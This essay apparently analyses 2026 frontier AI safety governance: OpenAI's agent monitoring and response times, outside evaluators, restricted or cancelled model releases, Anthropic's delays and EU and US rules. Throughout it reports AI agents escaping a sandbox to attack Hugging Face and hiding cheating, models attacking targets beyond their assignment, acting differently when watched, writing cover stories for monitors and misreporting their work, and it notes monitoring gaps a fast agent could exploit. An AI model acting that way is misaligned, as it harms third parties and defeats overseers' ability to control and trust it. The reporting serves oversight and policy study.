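NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the monitoring. Simple classifiers scan a model's internal activity for worrying patterns and pass anything suspicious to a reviewing model, along with a random 5% of the rest. An investigating agent examines the serious cases and can bring in people. In frontier reinforcement learning runs, the reviewing model checks activity without the classifiers, at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks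 at least every 30 minutes, which matters for agents that work for hours without a break.

OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through this system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is a useful result, but OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it built the system, and a replay can't show what agents would do if they knew about the new monitors.

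The response also takes time. In August OpenAI set a target of 30 minutes for an alert. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a likely breach of a critical boundary is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. This trigger is well designed because uncertainty leads to a pause. A central control can then stop a model's output within 35 seconds, so each research team doesn't have to build its own switch. The whole sequence may still take about an hour, which would have been fast enough in July, but an agent that needed only ten minutes to do serious damage would have finished before staff responded.

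### The outside evaluators

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's promise to have independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Zvi describes the terms and thinks OpenAI chose good partners but did not keep the pledge.

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims:

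1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The fourth claim supports the second and third, because a clean record in tests and internal use would be weak evidence if a model could plan subversion without being detected. The attack on Hugging Face would count against the second claim for the model involved, since it happened during a test and, according to Breakthrough Journal, the agents had covered up cheating.

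METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It had proposed a broader survey that would also have analysed internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face incident as an example. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Zvi compares to contract work.

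OpenAI says its rules balance deep access with security and confidentiality. Some of them are fair to the evaluators. For example, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

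Zvi objects that the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can talk only to certain people. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, and who had worked closely on METR's report about Hugging Face, also regard the agreements as a retreat. They argue that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's pledge, and nobody had a good answer. The three have a dispute with the company, but the published terms support much of what they say.

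This kind of access matters in practice. METR found the mistake in Anthropic's 2025 report by asking follow-up questions, which is harder when the scope and list of contacts are fixed in advance. Zvi also points out that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. For now, outsiders have to take the company's word that the approvals, dissents and automatic pauses in its guidelines happen as described.

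## Restricted, delayed and cancelled releases in 2026

Outsiders can check release decisions more easily than internal approvals, because customers know which models they can use. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each held back a leading model by giving it to a few users first, withholding some of its abilities, or dropping it. These choices protected fairly well against strangers misusing a model, but much less against models misbehaving on their own, a risk that by November worried many people inside the companies.

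### GPT-6 Astra without its strongest cyber functions

On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). Its framework requires safeguards during development at that level, so the company had to secure its own work before considering release to customers. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment projects when it moved Astra work to more secure computing environments. This was sensible, because freezing all the projects would also have stopped research that might make Astra safer.

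OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. It gave selected organisations access first and promised access to paying ChatGPT users and outside programmers within days. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through its Daybreak programme.

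OpenAI therefore made most of Astra's abilities generally available but restricted access to its hacking abilities. This suits the threat of a stranger using Astra to attack someone. But a network administrator looking for weaknesses asks much the same questions as an attacker, so any filter will block some honest users or let some attackers through.

The evidence on Astra's behaviour is mixed. In an internal OpenAI test of how safely models use a computer, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 3.4% for Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. But OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor. In tests of whether it could evade oversight, the model began to recognise when researchers were watching and changed its explanations to suit them. OpenAI says Astra still struggles to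 hide its reasoning on complex tasks.

The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports less reassuring results, which Britain's AI Security Institute published on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or services that the target relies on. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its assignment without being asked. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. The institute used a pre-release version of Astra, switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers), and ran the tests entirely in simulation.

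The released version has its classifiers on, so its rate should be well below 29.2%. That figure also counts completed attacks, which depend on the model's skill as well as its tendency to overstep. If both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and Sol succeeded in about a fifth of its attempts and Astra in almost all, the results would be close to the real ones even though both models overstepped equally often. Such a difference in skill is one way to reconcile the institute's figures with OpenAI's, though the two tests also set different tasks. A completed attack does the victim the same harm whether it results from greater willingness or greater skill.

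The testers with access to the full cyber abilities have the most reason to worry, because they work with fewer restrictions than the public, in conditions closer to the institute's. OpenAI can check that they are honest, but an honest expert might still discover that Astra has attacked a supplier without being told to. Since the institute tested a pre-release version, OpenAI may have known the results by 3 September, but its first customers did not.

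### GPT-6.1 Astra

The institute's results came out on the day the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi quotes the newspaper's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. Jain said it also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", because it continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

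Limiting OpenAI's model to a few vetted customers would have helped very little, because vetting selects honest people and this model would have misled them about its own actions. The appropriate remedy for a model like this is to retrain it. OpenAI hopes to do so from the same base model, the version that had learned to predict text but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

Sam Altman told CNBC that the decision was in the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Zvi credits OpenAI for announcing it publicly, and thinks the company could do without a new version less than a month after GPT-6 Astra. Altman's description seems fair, but it also limits what we can learn from the decision. Customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons for its choice. A model that customers loved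 but that was dangerous only once in a million tasks would be a much harder test of the company.

### Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and Gemini 4 Argon

Anthropic had faced the cyber threat earlier in the year, when its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. A blog essay, deepbitcheesebrew's *When Power Writes the Rules*, describes how the company first limited the model to Project Glasswing, a vetted coalition for defensive work. This gave the people who could fix the vulnerabilities some time before others could use a similar model to find them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, cites a post in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company held Mythos back from February to June.

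In June Anthropic published a joint system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models with different safeguards. Anthropic warned that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not reached the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Releasing two versions lets a company sell one widely and keep the less restricted one for customers it has checked, which is simpler than designing one set of filters for everybody. The company then has to protect the less restricted version from theft and from careless handling by customers.

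Google's reasons are harder to identify. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Google had cause to be careful, because twelve days earlier it had disclosed that a Gemini model broke into three companies in May during a test of its hacking ability, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports. But companies also restrict new products when they are short of computing power, and the restriction alone does not show which reason Google had.

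| Model | Leading threat | Option chosen | Published condition for wider access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber attacks by users | Vetted partners only | Unclear | Anthropic held Mythos back until June |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Misuse, including for weapons | Two versions with different safeguards | Unclear | Anthropic brought out new versions of both in November |
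| GPT-6 Astra | Cyber attacks by users | General release, with full cyber abilities for a few testers | Expansion through Daybreak | Public version refuses advanced cyber requests |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and exceeding its scope | No release | None, because OpenAI dropped it | OpenAI hopes to retrain from the same base model |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Unclear | Restricted access at first | Unclear | Google released four Gemini 4 models from mid-October to 18 November |
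| Anthropic's newest models, November | Misuse by users | General release paused | Better detection of misuse | Still on hold on 30 November |

The conditions for wider access are much vaguer than the Thames plan's limit of 50 barrier closures a year. For example, "better detection of misuse" could mean catching half of all attempts or nearly all of them.

### Matching the option to the threat

Restricted access works against misuse because the developer can choose its users. In a hypothetical example, a model has a million users, 100 of whom would use it to attack someone, and the developer limits access to 10,000 people. If it picked them at random, one attacker would remain on average. If its checks also turned away nine out of ten attackers, the average would be 0.1. The average number of attackers would then have fallen by a factor of 1,000, while the number of users would have fallen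 by a factor of 100.

If the danger is instead a model that occasionally exceeds its instructions, background checks don't help. The risk falls only in proportion to use, and by less if the remaining users are security experts who give the model longer tasks and more access than ordinary customers would. In the Thames section's regret example, restricted access likewise came out best overall but still lost heavily when the model misbehaved.

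Keeping a model inside the company removes nearly all outside users, but the risks of misbehaviour, theft and automated research remain. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so during a test, when no customers were using them.

Each threat therefore requires a different measure. A developer can limit misuse by choosing its customers, and theft by securing its servers. Misbehaviour by the model requires retraining, better monitoring and fewer permissions, wherever the model runs. Automated research requires limits on what the developer's own staff do with the model.

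### The debate inside the companies

In November some employees wanted to go further. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the arguments inside the two companies. The sources said that the models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy their monitors. Outsiders can't check this because the sources are anonymous and the models are secret, but it agrees with what OpenAI published about Astra's reasoning.

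The employees were debating three courses:

- keep future frontier models for internal use only
- keep the models inside, and sell narrower products for business, science or mathematics
- stop training new models

Restricting a model to internal use does not by itself adequately address these fears. If a model can deceive the people who monitor it, the danger begins when employees start using it. An Anthropic spokesperson made the same point to Mills, saying that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

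Narrower products are more promising. A customer who can only submit a mathematical problem and receive a proof has few ways to misuse the model, and the model needs few tools. As an example of how people can benefit from a model they can't use, Mills describes an Anthropic mathematician presenting a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with an unreleased version of Claude. A reader can check a proof without trusting the model that wrote it, but this isn't true of most work, such as a legal strategy or a large computer program. The full model would also still be running inside the company.

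Of the three, only ending training would prevent a more dangerous model from existing, at least at that company. It would not affect models that already exist. Some of the people Mills cites think the technical problems are fixable, while others think the companies should stop entirely. Several employees feared executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company's new safety requirements could slow releases.

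### Anthropic's delays

On 30 November, six days after Mills's article appeared, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which described what Anthropic was doing. He still thought a halt to AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, and wanted the industry to slow down instead. Anthropic had delayed or limited four things, and each of these measures suits a different threat.

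*General release.* Anthropic paused this for new frontier models because its safeguards against misuse were not good enough.

Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that the company separately limited internal use of one model while testing continued. The limit would help against misbehaviour, which the pause in general release does not address.

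Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, from November to January. It wanted to improve alignment and protection against theft of the weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks and that he would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

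*Research with new models.* For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Employees can still use the model for other work.

The 14-day wait is meant to address recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. Amodei thinks AI cannot yet do this without people but may soon be able to. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* cites METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

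The 14-day rule does little to slow progress at present. Suppose each new model lets researchers work 10% faster than the last. Withholding it for 14 days delays progress by about 1.4 days, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would delay it by 6 to 9 days. But if models could build a successor in a single day, the same 14 days would stretch each generation from 1 day to 15. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor, and the comparison is apt because the rule slows progress most when progress is fastest. Until then, the main benefit is having two weeks to examine the model.

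The rule has a serious gap, though, because it exempts safety research. A model that nobody has examined properly can start on that work immediately. Anthropic's own 2025 list of pathways included a model that deliberately does bad safety research. Amodei said on 25 November, according to Business Standard, that AI autonomy may need limits in alignment research. It would be safer to exempt only safety work that people can check, such as searching for software flaws.

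Tech Trenches objects instead that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can see when pretraining starts. Anthropic alone also decides what counts as safety research. Tech Trenches notes that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its share prospectus of 26 October. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on schedule on 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the delay was probably real. An outside evaluator could settle the remaining doubts by recording the planned date, the actual date and the standard the company had to meet.

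### The costs of waiting

Amodei wrote that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months by holding Mythos back. He considers a six-week delay very substantial when American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. He puts Chinese models 6 to 12 months behind. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were only a little over four months behind the leading closed models. Six weeks is about a third of the lead Mozilla estimated.

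The same estimate implies that restricting access to a dangerous ability delays its spread by only about four months, if anyone can then download a comparable model and remove its refusals. The benefit depends on how defenders use that time. Project Glasswing was a good use of it, because the partners could repair software that many other people depend on.

Restricted releases can leave defenders without the tools they need. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Amodei said that AI tools were finding problems on this scale across the industry. A hospital or a small company probably has many such issues too, but no access to the best model for finding them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the need for defensive systems the strongest argument he saw for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He also warned, in the passage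 that Willison (2026) quotes, that this need must not become an excuse for recklessness. In the same essay, OpenAI says it will withhold further scaling unilaterally if necessary.

The argument that access helps defenders is strongest for searching code and weakest for general release. Defenders need a model that finds flaws and suggests repairs, and a company can offer a narrow product that does this to many more organisations than the few dozen it might trust with the full model. But finding a flaw takes minutes, while a hospital may need months to install the repair, so widening access faster than people can install repairs would help attackers more than defenders.

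Competitors kept releasing models in the meantime. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November, and Google placed the last of these at the top of an index of coding agents. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Zvi had suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by holding back its own top models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. Anthropic released two in November and then paused. Fortune (2025) quotes a clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework under which the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

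Some critics doubt that the risks are as one-sided as the companies claim. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the timing of calls to slow down was suspicious, because cheap Chinese models were undercutting American ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute thinks many of the safety concerns are sincere but does not want companies to form a "safety cartel". A developer with the best model gains from a rule that slows everyone else. That is a good reason to have somebody other than developers set the conditions, but it is not evidence that the models are safe.

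### Which fallbacks the companies had ready

OpenAI had partly planned for GPT-6 Astra. It had set the Critical threshold and settled who would decide, but it had not specified the safeguards to go with the threshold. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. Withholding the cyber functions was a good fallback, but the company put it together late.

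OpenAI had less guidance for GPT-6.1 Astra. Its framework did not include deception as a tracked category, so it had no threshold for when a model was too deceptive to release. Staff tested the model, compared the results with the previous model's and made what looks like the right decision. A developer could make this comparison routine by, for example, deciding in advance never to release a model that does worse than its predecessor on honesty or on staying within its instructions, unless someone senior explains the exception in writing.

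Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview also went beyond its written policy, which did not list cyber attack among its four threats. Its November measures are also new, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents them as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He does promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain how he would find this out.

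Improvising has worked tolerably well so far. Most of these decisions delayed the companies by weeks or months, and the faults were plain enough for staff to find before release. Improvising is likely to work less well when the evidence is ambiguous and a delay would make a company lose its place in the market, because the people deciding will have a strong incentive to interpret the evidence as supporting release.

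Both companies now want governments or shared standards to set the conditions in advance. Amodei's proposed law would require testing, outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and risk assessments before companies train new frontier models or use them internally. It would also add the waiting period and let regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI notes that he gives no values for the thresholds. Zvi supports much of this but worries that companies could meet the letter of the requirements without meeting their purpose, since nobody has explained who would judge whether a risk assessment was good enough. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of an AI video company whom Freedom Bunker quotes, objects that the regulator would become a single point of failure.

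A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The thresholds would be based on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives each correct next piece of text a 1 in 8 chance has a perplexity of 8. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

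Monitoring is a good choice of condition, given what happened with Astra, but perplexity is a more doubtful choice of measure. Pachocki concedes that different companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Greek news site Infocom. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. And a measure of the base model would not detect the fault that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, because the better-behaved successor OpenAI hopes to train would start from the same base model and have the same score.

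## The European code of practice and its required risk scenarios

The European Union's AI Act already sets some of the conditions Amodei and OpenAI asked for in November. It requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. These are risks that arise from the models' most advanced abilities, could significantly affect the European market and could spread widely. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply, and developers who sign it must write scenarios for each risk.

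The requirement is one sentence long and lets the developer decide how many scenarios to use. It is still important, because the choice of scenarios affects how thoroughly the developer has to test its model. Whether developers take it seriously will depend largely on the European Commission, which by December 2026 was still only asking them questions.

### A voluntary code backed by a law

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, which took nine months. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might exceed that threshold within a few years.

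Developers choose whether to sign the code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the AI Act, but has to find its own way to show that it does. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the safety and security chapter may also shape what other countries expect of developers.

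### Finding the risks and writing the scenarios

Signatories must always assess four risks:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:* the model makes an attack or accident easier to cause or more damaging.
- *Loss of control:* people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence:* the model enables large, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
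- *Harmful manipulation:* someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other risks. They start by listing possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code gives examples, from major accidents to the concentration of power. Signatories must take into account incidents and near misses, what they learn from monitoring released models, and information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They then consider what could cause each risk and keep the risks that qualify as systemic.

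The code's list of possible causes of risk includes access to tools, the ability to evade human oversight and a tendency to collude with other AI models. A developer that combined those three might well have thought of something like the attack on Hugging Face. But each signatory decides which risks to rule out, so one that searches carelessly can end up with only the four compulsory risks.

For every risk that remains, signatories "will develop appropriate systemic risk scenarios". Their number and level of detail must also be appropriate. A scenario here means a situation in which the risk might materialise, so it is closer to a pathway than to a description of a possible future. For cyber offence, the scenarios might include a criminal group using the model to find weaknesses in hospital software and a thief running a stolen copy. The plural suggests that one scenario per risk is not enough,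 but the code sets no minimum and gives no example of a good scenario.

Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the relevant scenario would be. A developer whose scenarios include only amateurs can therefore run weaker tests than one that also considers a well-funded criminal group. A developer can also skip some requirements, including outside evaluation, if its new model is similar to one it has already judged safe. One condition is that it foresees no materially different scenario for the new model. Both rules make sense, but they give developers a reason to consider fewer scenarios.

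### From scenarios to a decision

The next step is risk modelling, in which the developer uses model tests, past incidents, forecasts and expert interviews to work out how each scenario could lead to harm. Some of the tests must be open-ended so that testers can find unexpected behaviour. The developer then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimates can be numbers or words such as "moderate", so Anthropic's ratings of "low" would probably be acceptable.

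The developer also has to decide how much risk it will accept. For each compulsory risk, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It can use other criteria for additional risks if tiers do not suit them. It must judge both each risk and the overall risk, though the code does not include a method for combining the individual risks.

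The limits must include a safety margin, because the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have understated its abilities, and the safeguards may fail. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks. New tools could raise the model's score by 15 points, and the tests may have understated it by another 5. The developer should then treat a score of 40% as the limit, even before allowing for safeguards that fail. The code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size, so a developer under commercial pressure could choose a very small one.

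Signatories must judge a model's risk acceptable before they continue developing it, offer it to customers or use it. If they do not judge the risk acceptable, or expect it to become unacceptable soon, they must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. They must also outline in advance the safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

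These last two requirements resemble the Thames plan, but the code does not require developers to work out when they must start building safeguards to have them ready by the forecast date. A signatory could correctly forecast that a model will reach the next tier in six months, describe safeguards that take a year to build, and still meet both requirements.

Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a report explaining why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that conclusion. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, which makes it harder to show only flattering results. The developer must update the report if one of the invalidating conditions occurs, after a serious incident or near miss, and normally every six months for its most capable models.

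A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. The AI Office sees the full documents, while the public gets at most a summary.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models and restrict access to them. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) adds that the AI Office can request technical documents and demand corrective steps. The maximum fine for inadequate safety precautions is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. WTOP News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes,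 illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the AI Office was adding 38 staff to monitor companies. The experts who led the chapter's drafting had called for 100 people in the office's safety unit alone.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

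On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models had attacked other companies. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that officials said in the summer that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said in November that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Monitoring therefore matters more than the five-day deadline, which a company cannot meet for an incident it has not noticed.

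On 1 December Virkkunen said that developers may not continue developing, marketing or using a model if its systemic risk is unacceptable. Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026) reports that she promised the Commission would make full use of its powers. Until then, the Commission's only known action on the safety of these models had been to request information. It had not announced a fine or ordered a company to withdraw a model.

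Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and regulators normally begin by asking questions. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and policy organisation, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. If so, the Commission has little time to show that poor answers have consequences.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act applies only to models already on the market, which would exclude models in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules will not apply during testing, but will apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the European market, as in the Hugging Face case.

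This interpretation lets the Commission act after an escape but does little to prevent one. It is also hard to reconcile with the code, under which signatories assess risk throughout a model's life, including its development before release. The July attack came from a test, so a developer needs its scenarios and safeguards most during testing, when the Commission may be unable to enforce them.

### What California and New York require

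California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The possible fines give developers a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to keep the commitments in them vague.

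The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm might come from help with a weapon of mass destruction, from a cyber attack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from a model that evades its developer's or user's control. A developer therefore has to consider several kinds of harm, but the law does not require it to work through several pathways to each.

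New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to SB 53. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires risk scenarios or a fallback release option. The closest requirement in SB 53 is that developers describe how they would respond to a critical safety incident. This is useful, but the response begins only after something has gone wrong.

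### How much the developers' frameworks contained

The frameworks that companies had published by late 2025 fell well short of the European code. Stelling and colleagues scored each company separately on every criterion and supported each score with quotations and reasons. Anthropic ranked first with 34%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

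| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

Risk identification had the lowest median score. It includes risk modelling, which turns scenarios into pathways, and the search for unlisted risks, which most companies had barely committed to. They typically named a few fixed categories, such as biological weapons and cyber attack, and had no process for detecting new threats. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because the frameworks used words such as "severe" with no way to measure them.

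The gap between what companies promised and what they could have copied from one another is largest in governance. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Both are ordinary practices in banks and airlines, so the novelty of AI is a poor excuse for lacking them. Novelty more plausibly excuses weak risk analysis, where even the industry's best practices combined scored only 39%.

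Low scores do not prove that signatories were breaking the code. The study covered published frameworks, while the AI Office receives unredacted ones. It also focused more on whether commitments existed than on whether they were good, and several companies have rewritten their frameworks since. Still, signatories had agreed to search for unlisted risks, and the published frameworks showed little sign that they were doing so.

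### OpenAI's answer to the code

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* five months after the study. The document is both OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and a public summary of the framework the company submits under the European code. It uses California's scale of harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, which is far below the thousands of deaths in the company's Preparedness Framework.

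OpenAI says it develops risk scenarios and threat models and tests its models against them. However, its public account of each risk consists mainly of capability tiers and does not include the scenarios behind those tiers.

| Compulsory risk | OpenAI's tiers | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three, from minimal help to enabling experts to create dangerous new threats | Threat models for nuclear and radiological risks |
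| Cyber offence | Three, from help with known methods to attacks on well-defended systems without human intervention | Nothing that OpenAI mentions |
| Loss of control | Three, from weak deception under prompting to evading human control undetected | All of it except self-improvement, which OpenAI considers less exploratory |
| Harmful manipulation | None | The whole approach |

The compulsory list has made some difference. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the code required it to address the risk again as harmful manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing before release. It may be right about influence campaigns, which involve many accounts and develop over time. But the code requires measurable tiers for all four compulsory risks, and OpenAI's approach, which it calls "exploratory", does not seem to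 meet that requirement.

The loss-of-control tiers also cover deception, which was not a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework. They measure how well a model could hide what it is doing, not how often it misleads people in practice. A model like GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore be too dishonest to release and still not reach a new tier.

OpenAI's safety margin is better developed. OpenAI treats a test result as the minimum a model might be able to do in real use, and it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. It also documents the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. Those conditions are potential triggers, but the public cannot judge them without seeing them.

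The framework names only the four compulsory risks. OpenAI may have searched carefully and found no others that met the definition, or it may have stopped at the required list. A short account of the risks it considered and rejected would show which happened.

### Should developers select the risks they cover?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, favours frameworks that focus on a few severe risks from the most advanced models. There are strong practical reasons for this. Good tests for biological weapons risks need biologists, laboratory data and months of work, and a company that spreads its experts across thirty risks may test none of them well. Many other harms, such as discrimination and privacy violations, already have their own laws and regulators. Companies that work on the same few risks can also share tests and compare results.

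The experts who drafted the European chapter accept part of this argument. In the statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the text, they ask the Commission to apply the rules only to risks specific to the most advanced abilities, because they worry that the AI Act will otherwise burden hundreds of ordinary models.

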